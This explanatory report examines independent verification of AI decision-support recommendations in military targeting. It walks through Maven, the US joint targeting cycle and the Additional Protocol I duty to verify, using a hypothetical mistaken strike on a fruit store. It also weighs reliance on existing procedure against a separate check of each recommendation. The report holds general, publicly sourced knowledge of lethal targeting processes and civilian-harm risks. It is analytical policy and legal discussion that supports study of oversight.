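# Independent verification of AI recommendations for lethal and other consequential military actions

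## How an AI recommendation becomes a military action

Armed forces now use software to sort surveillance data and propose what to attack, with which weapon and in what order. A person decides whether to act on the proposal. Independent verification means checking the proposal before anyone acts on it, using a method that would not simply repeat the software's mistakes. Armed forces already do some of this, and people disagree about how much more they should do.

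In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, US forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) gives a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Someone had to judge, from what appeared on a screen, that each of these targets was military.

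Some people think armies' existing procedures are good enough for such judgements. Others want a separate check on every recommendation, and still others want the recommendations to stop until states have agreed on rules. The process they are all arguing about has more steps and involves more people than the phrase "a human approves the target" suggests.

### Software that proposes

An AI decision-support system analyses data and proposes an assessment, a target or a course of action, but a person makes the decision. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) describes three functions such a system can perform: identifying relevant information in a mass of data, forecasting what may happen, such as where enemy troops will move, and recommending an action. One system can perform all three. In this report, a *recommendation*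 is any output that someone could act on, such as a target nomination, a ranking or an estimate of damage.

Once someone switches it on, an autonomous weapon finds, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It need not contain any AI, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a farmer for a soldier, it fires at the farmer, whereas a decision-support system that makes the same mistake endangers the farmer only if a person believes the output and acts on it. That leaves a chance to verify the output before anyone acts.

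The human decision between an AI recommendation and a military action can disappear. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the Patriot air-defence missile, which has a manual mode, where the operator decides whether to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, where the system engages by itself. A tired operator can also approve outputs without examining them. Blanchard and Bruun argue that when people do this, a decision-support system becomes an autonomous weapon in practice, whatever its label.

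Decision-support software is decades old. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, describe the older systems as rule-based. For example, an officer enters an aircraft's fuel and speed, and a formula returns its range, always giving the same answer for the same inputs. A sceptic can check the result by redoing the calculation on paper. Newer systems draw statistical patterns from large datasets, and people often find it hard to follow how a given input led to a given output, so a sceptic has to look for other evidence. Nadibaidze and colleagues are also wary of the word "support" because it assumes that the software strengthens the human decision, when in many reported cases it seems to have weakened it.

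The Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to apply computer vision to drone footage. CSIS reports that the system drew on 179 data sources at US Central Command in 2024, and it shows them all on one map. Computer-vision models draw a yellow box around possible targets in live video. In the same interface, the user picks a target, compares the aircraft or other weapons within reach by time, distance and fuel, gets a ranked list of options, orders the strike and watches the result. Commanders can also call up lists of targets by type (radar stations, missile batteries, senior officers) in order of importance, and Klare writes that the system can turn damage reports into new lists within minutes. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every US regional command uses the system. DefenseScoop's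 *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes a Pentagon memo of March 9, 2026, that set the end of the fiscal year as the deadline for making Maven a program of record, meaning an acquisition program with its own formal place in the budget.

Using AI in this way is faster. CSIS quotes an assessment that, in exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff in the Iraq war. CSIS also concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour. That may be right, but the supporting figures measure pace and headcount, not how often the smaller cell was wrong.

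### One target, start to finish

Suppose an army kept its trucks in two sheds behind a wall outside a town until four years ago. A farmers' cooperative has rented the sheds since then, and at harvest time it loads fruit there at night, when the air is cool. The enemy's target database still lists the site as a vehicle depot, and nobody on the enemy's side knows that the cooperative loads fruit there.

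The attacker's staff roughly follow the sequence in *JP 3-60* (2018), the US military's manual on joint targeting. The sequence has six phases, from the commander's objectives to the assessment after a strike, and staff may run parts of them at the same time. Other armies divide the work differently, but the tasks are much the same.

The process starts when intelligence staff decide where to point sensors such as satellites and drones. These might collect, for example, night images of trucks at a wall and some phone signals nearby. The staff could catch a gap in their own coverage. If the satellite passes only after dark, its images won't show the fruit pickers who arrive each morning, and nobody later in the process will notice that they are missing.

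The software then nominates a target. One model labels the trucks, another links them to the old depot entry, and the sheds move up a ranked list. An analyst sees a box, a label and perhaps a score, and accepts or rejects them. According to CSIS, analysts remain responsible for reviewing such labels, and Maven makes the review quick. A careful analyst might notice refrigeration units on the trucks, but would find it harder to notice that the imagery and the database are not independent evidence. Trucks at a wall look like an army's trucks largely because the database lists a depot there.

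Target developers take over at this point and do the slowest and most thorough part of the work. They open an electronic folder on the sheds and record what the site does, how it matters to the enemy and exactly where a weapon should land. They can look up the date of the depot entry, order daytime pictures or ask somebody who knows the town. The commander may also ask the intelligence agencies to vet the target, which means giving their own view of what it is. *JP 3-60* makes vetting optional and reserves it for targets with a high risk of mischaracterization or with both civilian and military uses, because vetting everything would overwhelm the agencies. Their answer does not bind the commander. Someone would have to suspect that the sheds' label is wrong before asking the agencies to vet them, and nobody suspects it.

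Target validation comes next. A board checks whether striking the sheds would comply with the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when troops may use force. Its members see the folder or a summary of it. Staff also compare the site with the no-strike list, a register of protected places such as hospitals, schools and embassies. A fruit store is unlikely to be on the list, but the law protects ordinary civilian buildings whether or not they are listed, so the sheds could still be protected even if the check finds no match.

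A military lawyer reviews the same folder and advises on whether the target is a military objective and whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The lawyer could notice that an assertion has no date or source and refuse to go further until someone supplies one. But a lawyer who accepts the facts as stated won't discover that a depot no longer exists, even if the legal reasoning is sound.

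Trained staff then choose a munition and estimate the collateral damage, meaning the incidental harm to people and things that are not lawful targets. They study the surroundings to do this, so they may be the first to see women with baskets on the road at seven in the morning. But they are assessing who else is near the target, so they may count people inside a supposed depot as soldiers, or not count them at all. Under *JP 3-60*, the estimate alone does not determine whether to strike, and cases above a set threshold go to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

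The commander gets a prioritized list of targets with a briefing, and approves, rejects or changes it. The sheds are one line on that list. The commander can ask when anyone last looked at them, and the only drawback is the time it takes to find out.

Finally, a crew flies the mission. The manual requires staff to confirm during execution that a planned target still matters and is accurately located. It also requires positive identification based on the target's characteristics, as shown by sensors. The sheds are where the folder puts them. Whether the crew sees the crates of fruit depends on the time of day, the altitude and the camera. If they do, they can still turn back. After the explosion, other analysts assess the damage and may recommend a second strike.

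By now at least eight people have helped judge the sheds. The analyst and the crew looked at the site itself, and the developers and damage estimators may have too. The others looked at a document about it. If the old database entry shaped that document, their agreement adds very little evidence.

### Targets that will not wait

The sheds do not move, so the staff can take days over them. *JP 3-60* calls it deliberate targeting when staff plan an attack in advance, and dynamic targeting when the target turns up, or becomes urgent, during current operations, usually within the current 24 hours. A missile launcher driving out of a tunnel is one example. For dynamic targeting, staff run a compressed sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. They still validate the target, at the start of the "target" step. The manual sets the same general standard of intelligence but allows less detail,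 and an attack can need much less coordination and approval when one aircraft carries both the sensors and the weapons.

There is some evidence that collateral damage assessment gets worse when time is short. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, cites Human Rights Watch's finding that during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, assessment usually worked rather well for planned targets but badly for sudden ones, because nobody had time to be precise. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by the AI Now Institute and Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, uses a fictional case to show what this pressure might look like for an analyst. Software has scored a man seven out of ten for likely membership of the enemy army, and seven is the threshold. The analyst has three minutes to review social media posts, phone contacts and camera sightings, with machine translation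 from a dialect the analyst cannot speak and no translator on duty. The analyst looks at some of the material, skips the rest and confirms. Because the case is fictional, it is not evidence of how real analysts behave, but it shows that a short enough time limit rules out some checks, such as calling somebody who speaks the dialect.

A platform that produces new target lists in minutes also blurs the distinction between planned and sudden targets. An analyst can now have as little time to review a fixed building as a moving launcher, even though the building doesn't require a quick decision.

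### The duty to verify

The law of armed conflict requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective, and not a civilian, a civilian object or something under special protection, such as a hospital. This rule is in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

What the duty requires depends largely on the meaning of "feasible". When Algeria joined the treaty, it declared that it understood the word to mean what circumstances, information and means allow at the time, according to the text reproduced by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. Quéguiner, then a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), still reads the duty as demanding. In his reading, an army need not own the most advanced sensors, but it must systematically use the most effective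 means reasonably available to it, and the commander must be convinced, on all the information at hand, that the target is military. Bombing on mere suspicion breaks the rule, but an honest mistake after proper checking does not, since the duty concerns the effort and cannot guarantee the result.

In case of doubt, Article 50 treats a person as a civilian, and Article 52 presumes that a normally civilian object, such as a house or a school, is not in military use. A former army depot may not be "normally civilian", so the fruit store could fall outside the presumption and depend entirely on the duty to verify. Article 57 also requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that civilian harm would be excessive. Because the rule doesn't specify who must do this, it applies to the aircrew as well as the planners. Quéguiner adds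 that if time passes between the decision and the attack, the attacker must update the information, which might well save the sheds.

By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the Protocol, according to the encyclopedia entry *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States and Iran signed but never ratified it, and Israel has not signed it. Quéguiner regards the duty to verify as older law that the Protocol codified, which would make it binding on those states too. How far the duty extends when software nominates a target is disputed.

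### Three jobs with one name

People use "verification" for three jobs, and a good deal of talking past one another comes from this.

One job is testing a system before anyone relies on it. Bloomberg (2026) reports that the Pentagon memo on Maven promises rigorous testing and evaluation standards. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires states to review whether new weapons, means and methods of warfare are lawful. Blanchard and Bruun find it unsettled whether this requirement covers decision-support software. The ICRC has argued that it does when the software is part of a weapon platform or influences how forces use their weapons.

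Testing measures a model's error rate over many cases, which can mislead about a single case. For example, suppose a hypothetical model scans 1,000 buildings, of which 20 are military depots and the rest are civilian. If it recognises 95 percent of the depots and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other buildings, it will flag 19 depots and 49 civilian buildings, so about seven in ten of the flagged buildings will be false positives. Even accurate error rates don't show which of the 68 flagged buildings are civilian, and the proportion of false positives would change in a town with more or fewer depots.

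Checking a single recommendation, for example by finding out whether a particular building is a depot tonight, is a separate task. The dispute over independent verification is mainly about this check, because it is the only one that comes after there is a specific target and before anyone attacks it.

After a strike, staff following *JP 3-60* assess the physical damage, the munition's performance and the collateral damage. This review can expose a wrong label, and so protect the next building, if someone checks what the sheds were as well as whether they were destroyed. An assessor who confirms only that two roofs collapsed will report a success. Where damage reports feed directly into new target lists, as Klare describes, a mistake that the review misses becomes part of the data used to compile those lists.

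### Other decisions, and why it matters whether they can be undone

Air strikes are the main case but not the only one. NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP 3.9*, defines a target as anything against which a force can use lethal or non-lethal capabilities, a definition the United States considers too broad. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* list AI in cyber operations, alongside autonomous weapons and decision-support systems, as an application of particular concern. As with the sheds, a recommendation to disable an enemy network raises the question of who else depends on it. The effects may take weeks to become clear, which slows later review. Nadibaidze and colleagues include early warning among the strategic uses of these systems. If software reports incoming missiles, the response may be a nuclear alert or worse, and there may be only minutes to check the report. Software that scores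 people for membership of an armed group can also lead to a man's arrest as easily as to a missile strike.

These cases differ in how far a mistake can be corrected. When a supply office orders the wrong spare parts on a software forecast, someone sends them back, so a weak check before the order does little damage. A wrongly detained man cannot recover the months he lost, but a court can release him, and he can provide evidence of the error by explaining who he is. A strike kills the person and destroys much of the evidence with him. A later check cannot save him, so the check before the strike has to catch the error.

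The reasoning fits into a line of arithmetic. Let *p* be the chance that a recommendation is wrong, *q* the chance that a check would catch the error, *H* the harm if nobody does, *r* the share of that harm that people could later undo, and *D* the cost of the delay. Checking is worth it when

*p* × *q* × (1 − *r*) × *H* > *D*.

For spare parts, *r* is close to 1 and the left side is close to zero. A lethal strike has an *r* of zero, so even a small chance of error can justify a check that takes substantial time and effort. Nobody can reliably estimate most of these terms in a war, so the inequality is useful mainly for identifying what people disagree about. Irreversibility does not always favour waiting. If the launcher from the tunnel fires while the staff are still checking, the deaths it causes are also irreversible and belong in *D*. The fruit store is a much easier case because it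 will still be there after the check.

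## The view that existing procedure and a responsible commander are enough

The trouble with the fruit store began with a stale database entry, a problem armies had long before they had AI. Defenders of current practice start from this point and treat a software recommendation as a lead, like a tip from an informant. They say a professional army already has a procedure for turning leads into targets or discarding them. In their view, that procedure can handle leads from a machine if it is sound, and any flaws in it should be fixed for all leads, including those that people find unaided.

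The Pentagon's leaders hold this view. "We follow the law and humans make decisions," Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee in 2026, according to Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) answered critics similarly in 2024, telling the Guardian that they used no AI system to identify terrorist operatives and that the Lavender software was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. Several IDF officials had acknowledged using AI tools for targeting support and intelligence analysis, according to *Beyond the Headlines* (2024), from the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at the US military academy at West Point, but the IDF deny that the tools make the decisions.

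### A lead among other leads

Michael Schmitt, a law-of-war scholar at West Point and the University of Reading, sets out the legal case in the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024). He examines two Israeli systems that the press had fiercely criticised. Gospel points analysts to buildings and other objects that may be military. Lavender gathers information on people who may belong to Hamas or another armed group.

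In Schmitt's account, which draws on the IDF's explanations, a Gospel suggestion goes to an intelligence analyst, who can apparently open the raw intelligence behind it and use information from other sources. The analyst checks the suggestion against a standing procedure that applies the treaty definition of a military objective, and may reject the suggestion. If the analyst accepts it, at least one intelligence officer senior to the analyst evaluates that judgement. A planning cell of operators, analysts and lawyers then decides whether and how to attack. Gospel is not used to estimate civilian harm.

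On this account, Lavender does even less. Suppose the army intercepts a call about a coming rocket attack from the phone of a suspected Hamas member. An analyst has to judge whether the man is a lawful target, and asks Lavender for everything on file about him. Lavender returns this faster than a search by hand would, but the analyst still has to make the judgement. Israeli experts cited in the Lieber Institute's *AI-Based Targeting in Gaza* (2024) likewise place both systems at the "very preliminary stages" of creating a target.

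Schmitt gives the same answer to press reports that officers sometimes approved Lavender's output in 20 seconds. He replies that this review is one step in a series, and that nobody can judge it without knowing how the output was produced and what happened afterwards. That is fair, but the later steps help only if someone in them asks again whether the target was identified correctly. In the case of the sheds, the lawyer and the commander worked from a folder that already listed the place as a depot. If the later staff ask only which bomb to use and who lives next door, the 20-second review was the only time anyone asked who the man was.

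In Schmitt's account, a senior officer is supposed to question the recommendation again, but Schmitt says he has no first-hand knowledge of how the IDF use either system. The IDF's standing procedure is not public, so he relies on US practice, where some targets need several independent sources. His essay therefore supports only the conditional claim that staff, rather than the software, still make the decision if they follow steps like these. Press accounts of Israeli practice describe some analysts accepting whatever the systems generate, and Schmitt calls such reports "especially troubling".

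The American version of the argument is better documented publicly. Waldman and Paradis (2022), in *The Biden Administration Faces a Reckoning Decades in the Making*, judge that no major armed force has ever done more than the United States to build the law of war into its use of air power. Planned strikes normally get at least 24 hours of preparation, and the manual assumes up to ten days. Staff must take stricter precautions as the expected civilian harm rises. These procedures are the same whether a person or a program first proposed the target.

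The argument depends on the specialists still being there. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, says that in conventional planning, many people with different expertise check one another as they work. An AI may consider the same factors, he says, but it is almost impossible to understand how it reached its answer. When 20 people do the work of 2,000, as in the Army exercises with Maven, targets may go through steps with the same names but with far fewer people able to disagree.

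### People make mistakes too

In August 2021, after a suicide bomber killed nearly 200 people outside Kabul airport, US forces bombed a car that they believed was carrying another bomb. The strike killed an aid worker and seven children. Waldman and Paradis cite it as one of many cases in which faulty intelligence had fatal consequences, and they describe no role for AI in it. Anyone who proposes extra checks only for AI recommendations has to explain why the Kabul strike should have had fewer checks.

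Schmitt goes further and argues that software can remove some causes of such mistakes. Staff overlook reports or send them to the wrong desk, and a system that searches all the files may find what a tired analyst missed. It can also update its information faster, which lowers the risk of relying on old data. He even thinks it arguable that an army that has such a system and fails to use it would, in some circumstances, breach its duty to take feasible precautions. In the fruit store case, however, the system would find the cooperative's lease only if somebody had recorded it in the files. Otherwise, it would still return the old depot entry.

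Schmitt says the benefit depends on the accuracy and reliability of the process behind the output, but there is little evidence of either. The Kabul strike shows that unaided people kill civilians by mistake. Showing that AI-assisted staff do so less often would require comparing error rates for similar targets under similar pressure, and neither the Pentagon's assurances nor the IDF's published replies include such a comparison.

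Schmitt also doubts that officers will simply obey the machine. In his experience, people in combat often trust their instincts over machine-generated information, and commanders are especially reluctant to give up control. This is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice when it is right. He points out that it can also endanger civilians, since an analyst may dismiss a correct warning. Automation bias is the opposite tendency, to follow a machine's advice when other available evidence shows it is wrong. Experiments with reviewers could show which tendency is stronger in a targeting cell more reliably than anyone's recollection of commanders.

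The time that software saves can go to assessing each target more thoroughly, as Schmitt argues faster sorting allows, or to processing more targets. In a hypothetical case, an analyst with a six-hour shift and 12 possible targets has 30 minutes for each. Gathering the files takes 20 minutes, which leaves ten for thinking. If software cuts the gathering to two minutes, the analyst has 28 minutes to think about each target. But if the command responds by sending 60 targets per shift, the analyst has six minutes for each and only four for thinking, less than half the time available before the software.

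US commanders have mostly described using the saved time to strike more targets. General Michael Kurilla, who led US Central Command until 2025, said that his headquarters had built a system able to strike more than a thousand targets every 24 hours. Lyngaas reports Kurilla's view that data analytics and later AI allowed a dramatic increase in strikes, and adds that more data also created a need for more people to review the results. Schmitt's argument can still hold at the higher tempo if a command hires reviewers in proportion. But this requires putting the saved time into review, which the software does not guarantee.

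### What another step would cost

The law requires feasible checks, and what is feasible varies. According to Schmitt, staff can verify a rocket launcher very quickly, while a person who may be taking part in hostilities but is not fighting at the moment requires far more effort. A rule requiring a separate check of every recommendation would treat the two cases alike. Defenders of existing procedure prefer to let the commander fit the check to the case.

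Supporters of this view can cite real battles, such as the one at Deir al-Zour in Syria in 2018, when about 500 Russian mercenaries and pro-Assad troops attacked 40 American special operators. Waldman and Paradis describe how coalition aircraft killed 200 to 300 of the attackers overnight, with no US casualties. It was clear who the targets were, and a second opinion on each would have done more harm than good. Hegseth made the point more generally on September 30, 2026, when he announced a new command for autonomous warfare. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

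Officers are also tempted to bypass a procedure they find too slow. The same special rules that saved the Americans at Deir al-Zour let other units skip the targeting process by invoking self-defence. A unit that does so need not follow even the shortened sequence for dynamic targeting. In 2017 special operations forces had a bomber drop three 2,000-pound bombs on the Tabqa Dam, which was reportedly on a list of places not to strike. An Air Force officer told the New York Times that by late 2018 about 80 percent of US sorties in the campaign against the Islamic State were self-defence strikes.

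The exemption gives defenders of the existing procedure a respectable argument against new steps, since each one makes the exemption more attractive. It also damages their main claim, because a layered procedure cannot protect anyone in the four sorties out of five that do not go through it. Waldman and Paradis think the procedure itself is disciplined and want automatic audits of the strikes that avoid it. A supporter of the existing system could accept those audits without giving up anything essential.

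### US policy at the end of 2026

US policy on AI and lethal force rests mainly on Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and last updated in 2023. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive leaves "appropriate" open to interpretation. Lyngaas finds that the law sets no explicit limits on where in the targeting process forces may use AI. The directive makes commanders responsible for the decision and its consequences.

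The directive focuses on how people select and engage targets with an autonomous weapon, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and Clark calls extending it to planning software a "big change". It therefore largely excludes a program that puts the sheds on a list and leaves the bombing to an aircrew. Even which weapons it covers is disputed. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

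Targeting doctrine has also changed. The six-phase sequence used for the sheds comes from the joint manual's 2018 edition, the latest available to the public. The Pentagon revised the manual in September 2024 and again, without announcing it, in April 2026. *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*, a Bloomberg report in the Straits Times, quotes from the new text. The text describes current practice as using "human in the loop" systems, in which a person initiates actions. It also envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and adds that future warfare may require completely autonomous systems.

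"Actions" could mean anything from redirecting a drone to launching a strike. If it includes strikes, the change from approval to monitoring would undercut the view this section describes. Today the sheds can't be attacked until somebody approves it. Under monitoring, the attack could go ahead unless somebody stopped it, so "humans make decisions" would mean only that a human could interrupt. An officer who was busy with another screen would have the same effect as one who had looked and agreed.

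The drafters warn against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight and write that automation does not replace human thinking. They call for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but do not supply them. They also think AI could help corroborate what staff have collected by comparing data from several platforms. Some targeting experts have similar hopes, for example for an automatic comparison with public sites such as Google Maps that would flag anomalies for a person to review. Such a comparison might have caught the fruit store if the cooperative had listed itself on one of those sites.

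In June 2026 President Trump directed the military and the national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). A presidential memorandum released that month gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to The Straits Times. The deadline passed in September, and by early December no news outlet had reported that the Pentagon had issued the update. It may have done so quietly, as it did with the targeting manual. Because the order concerned autonomy in weapons, even an update issued on time might not have changed the rules for target-nomination software.

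Section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, in the committee's version of May 2026, would require the Pentagon to update its policy on AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force. It names target development, engagement recommendations and weaponeering (choosing the munition for a target). The new policy would have to classify systems by their consequences and by how much people are involved, set requirements for validation, override, audit trails and training, and include procedures for fielding systems rapidly after their models or data change. The Pentagon would have a year to update the policy and would not have to suspend anything in the meantime. The section does not require a separate check of each recommendation.

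That text had not become law by mid-November 2026. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) recounts that the House passed the wider defence bill on July 22 by 216 votes to 212, but the Senate had already failed, by 50 votes to 46, to open debate on its own version and has not returned to it since. Committee staff were negotiating a compromise, and both bills expire if Congress does not finish by January 3, 2027. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that, in a December 3 memo, the Pentagon still planned to work with Congress that month on legislative proposals for the new autonomous-warfare command.

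The Senate committee approved its own AI rules. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, describe a provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force. The provision would write the Pentagon's stated position into law, but it would still allow a human to approve the use of force very quickly. The defence act for fiscal 2026, which Congress did enact, includes a standard framework for assessing the AI models that the Pentagon uses, according to the Institute for Law & AI, but such a framework does not check individual targets.

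### Who answers, and who checked

Because so few rules are specific to the software, much depends on the commander. The revised doctrine makes commanders responsible for priorities, effects, timing and compliance with the law, whatever automated tool they use. A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that responsibility for lawful use lies with the human operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

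The case for relying on existing procedure and a responsible commander is about incentives. If the officer who approves the attack on the sheds expects investigators to ask, should it go wrong, when anybody last looked at the place, she has a reason to ask first. She might have less reason if an outside reviewer had already cleared the target, because she could then point to the reviewer. So a defender can argue that a separate check would make the officer on whom the system depends less careful.

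Critics answer that holding someone responsible after an action does not show that anyone checked the recommendation beforehand. Brian Hudson, a journalist writing in Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that a person is not exercising independent judgement if they see only a final recommendation, cannot inspect the data behind it and have seconds to decide. He writes that afterwards the company can say it supplied a platform, the Pentagon can say software only supports decisions, and the operator can say the data arrived already ranked.

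Part of this objection can be answered well, because the duty to verify applies before the attack. In law, a responsible commander is therefore one who took feasible steps to verify, and accepting responsibility for the result does not replace those steps. Schmitt makes the same point when he insists that neither Israeli system relieves analysts of their duty to make reasonable determinations. He does not think later punishment can replace verification before an attack.

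But an officer's duty to check does not show that the officer checked, and the incentive works only under conditions that are often missing. The officer has to expect an investigation. The Pentagon opened one after the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, but had published no final conclusion when Hudson wrote. Investigators also need evidence. Waldman and Paradis report a Rand Corporation finding that the team tracking civilian casualties in the campaign against the Islamic State received much less video of self-defence strikes than of planned ones. Accountability was therefore weaker for self-defence strikes, which had also been checked less beforehand.

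Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that investigators would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI system involved. An officer who relied on the same system as everyone else in the command will usually look reasonable. If the whole command has stopped opening the raw data, fear of blame no longer gives anyone a reason to open it.

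This problem grows with the number of targets. A commander who approved a thousand targets in 24 hours, without sleeping, would have about 86 seconds for each. In practice commanders delegate, so responsibility is spread across many officers with varying authority. A Senate bill on GovInfo would define a "designated commander" for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons as the highest-ranking officer with command authority over the weapon. That would make it easier to identify who is responsible, but that officer is also likely to be the furthest from the evidence.

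So the objection refutes the claim that a responsible commander is enough, but not the claim that existing procedure is enough where staff follow it and someone in it re-examines what the target is. To identify those cases, an army needs a record, made before the strike, of who looked at which source and how old the source was. The Pentagon already asks for something like this for its own software. Under guidance that took effect in September 2026, described in MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, developers must treat AI-written code as unverified input, a person must approve AI changes to safety-critical functions, and teams must keep a record of the models and significant datasets they used. A similar record for the sheds would have shown a four-year-old entry and no daytime photograph, and the commander could have read it before the aircraft took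 off.

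## The view that each recommendation needs a separate check

A record of who looked at which source would show a commander whether anyone had checked the sheds, but would not by itself make anyone check them. Many lawyers, researchers and humanitarian organisations therefore say that somebody should test a recommendation against evidence other than the software's own output before a force acts on it.

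Their complaint reached Congress on September 16, 2026, at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university ethics centre. Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to secure control over AI-enabled decisions. A record that someone pressed an approval button does not prove that the person was in control or could have refused.

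### Where to put the check

The ICRC comes closest to asking for a check every time. In its April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, the ICRC asks users to compare a system's output with all other reasonably available intelligence, and never to base a legal assessment on the output alone. This applies to decisions about whom to detain as well as whom to attack.

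In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, the legal scholar Renato Wolf (2025) finds that earlier writers, including the lawyers Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo, have concentrated on the operator's available time, knowledge and biases. Wolf agrees that the operator is central, but he looks for precautions that people can take before a recommendation reaches the operator. He also draws on work by Blanchard and Bruun, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), about bias that enters a system through its data.

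More time helps an operator who is in a hurry, but it helps much less if the operator spends it looking at the same bad data.

### A duty at every stage

Lawyers usually explain the duty to verify with examples about status, such as whether a bridge serves the enemy's army. Wolf argues that the duty covers every step at which a mistake could put a civilian under attack. In his example, an army carefully gathers evidence that a factory is a military objective, then keeps its pilots safe by ordering them to bomb from very high altitude. At that height the pilots can't tell the factory from similar civilian ones, and they hit the wrong building. The army would still have complied with the duty to verify if that duty ended once the lawyers had classified the factory.

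Some authority supports his view. NATO aircraft hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during the Kosovo war because planners had mistaken it for a different building, and legal writers discuss that error under the same duty. A committee that reviewed the bombing for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal said commanders must gather intelligence on potential targets and direct their forces to use available technical means to identify targets during operations.

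The argument from purpose is strong, because a rule meant to keep civilians from being attacked by mistake would achieve little if it ignored half the ways that happens. The rule's wording gives less support, since it places the duty on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and an engineer who chose a model's features two years before the war arguably did neither. Wolf's reading is therefore most convincing if the duty falls on the commander who adopts the system, who would have to find out how the engineer built it. The ICRC takes a different approach to this gap and addresses some of its recommendations directly to developers.

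### From a class of people to one man

Wolf illustrates his stages with press accounts of two Israeli systems, Lavender and Where's Daddy?, without vouching for the accounts. To avoid the disputed facts, suppose instead that an army is looking in a city for an armed group's fighters, who wear no uniform. A phone repairman who lives there has no connection with the group.

The army begins by deciding which class of people it may lawfully attack, a stage Wolf calls legal qualification. Suppose its lawyers define the class as everyone on an armed group's payroll, and the group also runs the city's water office. A clerk who sends out water bills then becomes a target. Later checks won't catch the mistake, because she is on the payroll and so fits the definition. The precaution is to test the definition on borderline jobs before anyone compiles a list, and to narrow it to people who fight. Wolf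 sees few signs that states intend to use AI for this step, so the necessary precautions are the same as before AI.

Next the army chooses a method for sorting residents into targets and everyone else. Soldiers can judge the people they meet, analysts can read files, or software can score the files and an analyst can confirm the result. A soldier at the repairer's door would see 40 phones on a bench, but the software has only his records, in which 40 phones look suspicious. To reduce the risk of such mistakes, the army can test each method on people whose status it already knows and compare how often each one mislabels a civilian. Wolf sees no intrinsic reason why software must do worse.

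Most of his analysis concerns the third stage, the choice of features. Some features, such as carrying ammunition for the group, themselves make a person a lawful target. Others are proxies, which only tend to accompany membership. A uniform is an excellent proxy in a war between regular armies. Press reports on Lavender mentioned weaker ones: changing phones often, changing addresses often, and belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant. The repairer changes phones all the time and has customers of every kind in his chats, so he matches two of the three.

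Weak proxies can be informative in combination. In Wolf's example, a person who shows all ten of a system's proxies has a 90 percent probability of being a target. With nine, the probability falls to 80 or 75 percent, depending on which one is missing. The army then has to decide what probability is high enough. Wolf imagines a strict rule under which 99 of every 100 people flagged are targets, but half of the real targets go unflagged. In a city with 1,000 fighters, that rule flags 500 of them and about five civilians. To extend his example, suppose a looser rule flags 800 fighters, but only 90 percent of the people it flags are fighters. It then also flags about 89 civilians. Compared with the strict rule, it adds 300 fighters and about 84 civilians to the army's list. The precaution is to measure such figures before using the system, and to change the features or the cut-off if too many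 civilians would be flagged.

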